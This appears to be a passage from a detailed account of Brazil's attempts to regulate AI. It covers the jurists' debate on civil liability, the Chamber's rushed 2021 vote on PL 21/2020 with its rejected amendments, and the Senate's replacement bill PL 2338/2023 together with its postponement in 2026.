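Schreiber mainly argued that AI is a tool, and that one liability regime for all its uses would be like one regime for every use of medical techniques. In Sampaio's example, a doctor who follows an app's advice still makes the decision and should be liable only for negligence. But the owner of a fully self-driving car would probably face strict liability, because the Superior Court of Justice already holds car owners liable when someone else drives the car negligently. She thought a single regime was a mistake, but if she had to choose one for the developers and manufacturers of both products, she would choose strict liability.

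Rosenvald called item VI a great simplification of a complex subject. He described a continuum from fault to strict liability, with presumed fault in between. Even under strict liability, he wanted courts to treat exceptionally careful companies more favourably. He was also open to a list of high-risk activities that could change with the technology.

Most of the speakers thought the bill should leave liability out altogether rather than replace item VI with a better rule. Asked whether the bill should deal with liability, Schreiber said "no way", Mulholland called the idea harmful and Sampaio called it reckless. They thought a general bill could not be specific enough, and that the Civil Code, the Consumer Code and the Constitution already offered workable answers.

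André Lucas Fernandes, a lawyer and founder of the research institute IP.rec, disagreed with that conclusion. In *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva* (2022), he accepted the panel's case against fault-based liability but argued that fault and strict liability were not the only options. He reasoned that a victim often cannot prove what happened inside an AI system, while a company under truly strict liability can defend itself only if the law expressly allows it. He gave Brazil's law on nuclear damage as an example of truly strict liability.

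He proposed an intermediate form of liability, which he called "transubjective", a term he took from the jurist Pontes de Miranda. The law would hold a company liable for harm it caused indirectly, for example through badly built training data, much as it already does for poor supervision of others. The company could defend itself, but only on grounds set by law.

This disagreement is partly about words. Mulholland used "strict liability" for a system that already lets companies contest causation, and the Consumer Code has its own list of defences. In practice, those rules are fairly close to what Fernandes wanted. His stronger point was that Brazilian courts apply the law so creatively that an explicit rule would protect both sides better than having none.

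### What the jurists put in its place

The commission wrote a rule despite the panel's advice. Its draft, in the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), requires anyone who supplies or operates an AI system to repair in full any harm it causes, however autonomous the system is.

Liability is strict for systems of high or excessive risk. For all others, the law presumes fault unless the defendant disproves it. Suppliers and operators can escape liability by proving either that they did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it, or that the harm came entirely from the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event. Consumer claims stay under the Consumer Code.

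The split by risk resembles the European Parliament's recommendation of 2020. It also takes up an idea from an amendment by Deputy Bohn Gass, which the Chamber had rejected. Under that amendment, the liability regime would have depended on the type of AI, its risk, its autonomy and the nature of the agents involved. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto report that in October 2021, specialists who warned of "generalised irresponsibility" asked the Senate to adopt the same wording.

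The rejected job applicant would gain most from the jurists' draft. If the scoring model counted as high-risk, she would not need to prove negligence. If it didn't, the employer would have to show that it had been careful. But the draft makes suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable only "to the extent of their participation" in the harm, which is close to the limit in Canziani's paragraph 3. The employer and the software company could therefore still argue over their shares, which could delay her compensation.

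## The consultation, the vote of 29 September 2021 and the bill's fate in the Senate

Canziani had promised dialogue until the text was ready, and she had some time for it in the twelve weeks after the urgency vote. The science and technology committee held at least one public hearing, on 8 July 2021, and written comments were still arriving around the end of August. But the most detailed comments, from the FGV and Data Privacy Brasil, dealt with Bismarck's original articles. On 28 September, the day before the Chamber voted, Canziani presented the substitute that replaced those articles.

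### What the committee heard

Cozman, Spíndola and Paulo Curado spoke on 8 July. Curado was the innovation director of CPQD, a private research centre with more than 900 employees that develops speech recognition and fraud detection. He was also president of an AI innovation network linked to the science ministry, according to his slides, *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 021/2020*.

The speakers were discussing Bismarck's bill, which still had its separate articles on rights and duties. According to the news report that ABES republished, one speaker asked for a broad debate with wide participation.

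Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, also spoke at a committee hearing, and the group followed up with a written note and a table of suggested wording. It probably finished the note in late August 2021, since a link in one footnote expired on 25 August. The group was still commenting on the bill's "original version" at that point.

The group thought Bismarck's stated objectives were too economic. It wanted the bill to promote competition, because companies that hold a lot of data can shut others out of the market. It also asked for two new principles, precaution and prevention. Precaution would give developers less freedom as a threat to fundamental rights became clearer, and in serious cases would bar them from using the system. Prevention would require them to keep testing and auditing a system after launch. The people a system might affect, and groups representing them, would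 have a say before anyone deployed it.

Canziani's text overlaps with part of the group's note. Bismarck had listed five foundations for the use of AI, and the text the Chamber adopted lists fifteen, including the protection of competition. It also includes a principle of security and prevention. But it has no principle of precaution and gives affected people no say before deployment, and one of the new foundations is the freedom of business models. If Canziani did draw on the note, she took the parts that would burden companies least.

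### From the draft of 28 September to the adopted text

The Chamber called the text it adopted a *subemenda substitutiva global*, or "global substitute sub-amendment". In Brazilian parliamentary usage, a sub-amendment responds to an amendment, and a global one replaces the whole text. The name suggests that Canziani revised her substitute after other deputies had filed amendments, so the text that passed probably differed from the draft of 28 September.

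The main choices hardly changed, however. The adopted text keeps the features of the 28 September draft that ABES and fourteen other associations praised in their manifesto, such as sector regulation without a new authority. That draft already limited each agent's liability, as a general rule, to its own participation.

Smaller wording changes could still matter. The economy ministry's innovation unit quoted the words "tangible" and "real". If those words came from an earlier draft, dropping them made it slightly easier for a regulator to justify a rule.

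If the fifteen associations wrote their manifesto before the vote, they had about a day to agree on it, which suggests that some of them had seen earlier drafts. It isn't improper for a rapporteur to show drafts to industry, but the bill's supporters would then have known the text better than a group like Data Privacy Brasil, which had commented in detail on a version that Canziani was about to replace.

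### Had the debate matured?

The associations argued that the debate had matured enough for Brazil to pass a law setting out principles. They cited public hearings, the work of a parliamentary group on the digital economy, and the national AI strategy led by the science ministry. Some had followed the subject for years, and they saw notable progress in the first half of 2021.

This is a fair description of the general debate about AI policy. Data Privacy Brasil, for example, had contributed to a public consultation on the national strategy in 2020. But deputies can't use a consultation on a strategy to judge whether a particular article on liability is well drafted.

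Congresso em Foco reports that PSOL, the only party to oppose the bill, complained of too little discussion and too few hearings. The complaint is hard to rebut in the case of the substitute, because the one day between its presentation and the vote was too short to organise a serious hearing on the final draft.

The associations conceded that a detailed debate still lay ahead, that the real risks of AI were not yet well understood, and that the United States and Europe had not reached a consensus on regulation. The FGV researchers had also cited a lack of consensus, but they concluded that the Chamber should slow down. The associations preferred to settle the principles first and leave the details to regulators and later laws.

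That is not a good answer, because the substitute contained more than principles. It also set strict conditions for any new rule on AI and made fault-based liability the preferred approach for rule-makers. The Chamber made these choices about the details before the detailed debate had taken place.

### The sitting of 29 September 2021

The Chamber met remotely, with the AI bill first on the agenda. The official summary, *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2021), lists the speakers in order with the subject of each speech.

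The sitting opened with a motion to take the bill off the agenda. Six deputies told their parties how to vote on it, and some used the time for other business. Enrico Misasi of the Green Party, for example, asked for a vote on a bill against the killing of dogs and cats in public animal-control centres. The motion failed, and Canziani delivered her report.

Leo de Brito of PT then argued for postponing the debate by one sitting and said the text needed adjustments. PT could still use such motions because the May change to the standing orders had barred them only in a sitting that approved urgency, and the urgency vote had taken place twelve weeks earlier. Seven more deputies told their parties how to vote, and the debate went ahead.

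The debate was short. The summary lists five deputies besides Canziani as debating the bill, two of them from PT. Another deputy used a turn to speak about public-sector reform and the health service. A bill on a cooking-gas subsidy, debated later in the same sitting, drew at least nine speakers.

Canziani warned that failing to pass the bill that day would discourage investment. That seems unlikely, since PT's motion asked for a delay of only one sitting and the bill still had to go through the Senate, though investors may have cared whether Brazil had an AI law at all. Valtenir Pereira of the Brazilian Democratic Movement (MDB) argued more broadly that AI was advancing science, farming and economic growth around the world and that Brazil could not fall behind.

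Brito then withdrew PT's remaining delaying motions, and the party supported the bill. The summary doesn't include a reason for the change. PT kept its requests for separate votes on two amendments, so it may have judged that it would gain more from those than from delaying a bill that was going to pass anyway.

Bismarck spoke for his party, the PDT, just before the main vote. He congratulated Canziani, thanked Brito for dropping the motions and asked deputies to approve the text, which lacked most of the duties in his own bill. After the vote he thanked Canziani, the party leaders and a federal judge, Caroline Tauk.

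The figure of 413 votes to 15 comes from TozziniFreire, since the official summary gives no totals. It fits the press account of broad support and one party opposed. But PSOL had won only ten seats at the 2018 election, so some of the 15 votes against must have come from deputies of other parties. The other 85 of the Chamber's 513 members voted neither for nor against.

### The two rejected amendments

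The main vote left the separate votes (*destaques*) for afterwards. There were two, both on PT requests, and the Chamber rejected both amendments. The accounts label and describe them differently:

| Account | First separate vote | Second separate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Official summary | Floor amendment 2 | Floor amendment 3 |
| Congresso em Foco | "Destaque 4": a prior, published impact study for high-risk AI | User participation to prevent discrimination |
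| TozziniFreire | An impact report for high-risk AI | Diversity measures by public bodies |

The numbers 2 and 4 don't necessarily conflict. A *destaque* is a request for a separate vote, and an amendment is the text that deputies vote on, so each can have its own number. If the press described the votes in the order they took place, the impact study was amendment 2 and user participation was amendment 3. This is the most likely match, but the order is the only evidence for it. The two descriptions of the second amendment may each cover part of the same text.

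TozziniFreire wrote that deputies had proposed two amendments, but there were at least three by the official numbers. The firm probably counted only those that got a separate vote. Neither account mentions Bohn Gass's proposal to vary liability by type of AI, which probably failed without a separate vote.

The impact-study amendment would have changed the bill more. Bismarck's article 13 had let public authorities ask for impact reports, but PT wanted to require a study before anyone developed a high-risk system, whether or not an authority asked, and to make the results public. In the credit-scoring example, rejected applicants could have read what the bank had found about the risk of bias. But the substitute didn't define high risk, so unless the amendment added a definition, companies would have been unsure whether they had to do a study.

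User participation might have exposed discrimination that a developer had missed. Its value would have depended on who took part and whether the company had to act on what they said. Both PT amendments resemble requests in Data Privacy Brasil's note, which had called for human rights impact reports and a role for affected people. The group's detailed comments were on the old text, but deputies still voted on two similar ideas.

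### The Senate starts again

The Senate formally received the bill on 3 February 2022, four months after the Chamber's vote, according to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*. On the same day, the Senate's presidency joined it to other AI bills.

The Senate's president then set up the commission of jurists through Act 4 of 2022. According to the Senado Federal, the commission was to help draft a substitute for PL 21/2020 and two Senate bills, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission.

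The jurists held public hearings on 28 and 29 April and on 12 and 13 May 2022. According to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), each speaker had 15 minutes, three times as long as in the Senate's debate of July 2021, and half an hour of discussion followed. The subjects included transparency, civil liability and tools to encourage innovation, and one panel on 12 May dealt with bias and discrimination.

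The commission also invited written comments, and many contributors disliked the bills' definitions of AI. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, found that none of the bills had a definition that would work in law. According to the Senado Federal's review of the comments, academics generally considered the definition in PL 21/2020 too narrow. These comments, unlike most of those from 2021, dealt with the text that the Chamber had passed.

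In May 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, introduced a new bill, PL 2338/2023, based on the jurists' draft, instead of the draft going forward as a substitute for the Chamber's bill. Under Brazil's constitution, a bill that the second house amends goes back to the house where it started, which decides on the changes. Starting a new bill in the Senate would therefore give the Senate the last word, which the Chamber would have had if the Senate had amended PL 21/2020.

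A temporary Senate committee on AI studied the new bill together with PL 21/2020 and the other pending proposals. Its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, had been among the senators who requested the July 2021 debate. Speakers at a committee hearing on governance in July 2024 included the banking federation, Google and the singer Marisa Monte. By that month Gomes was recommending that the Senate approve PL 2338/2023 and declare PL 21/2020 moot.

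The committee approved his report on 5 December 2024, at its 24th meeting. The full Senate approved urgency the same day and passed the bill on 10 December. Like the Chamber, the Senate used a fast procedure, but only after its committee had finished. By then, senators had filed well over 200 amendments.

The Senate shelved PL 21/2020 and six other bills on 10 December because the new text had made them unnecessary. It never voted on the merits of Canziani's version.

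### PL 2338/2023 in the Chamber

Canziani, by then in the Social Democratic Party (PSD), got a second chance to shape the law when the Senate's bill, PL 2338/2023, reached the Chamber. She became chair of the special committee on the bill. Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas party (PP) became rapporteur, and Bismarck holds neither post. In a May 2025 interview with Congresso em Foco, *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado*, Canziani said the Chamber wanted a more technical and plural debate.

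This time the committee planned its consultation in advance. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set aside June to September 2025 for public hearings, to be followed by a report and a committee vote. It grouped speakers so that each panel would include different views. *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025), a summary by two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, records that Canziani was still opening hearings on 16 September.

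In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, postponed the vote on AI regulation (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Motta said that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate. Those talks make sense because the Senate can reject any changes the Chamber makes.

In July 2026 Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026). That left Brazil without a general AI law during the campaign, although companies had to comply with strict requirements from the Superior Electoral Court.
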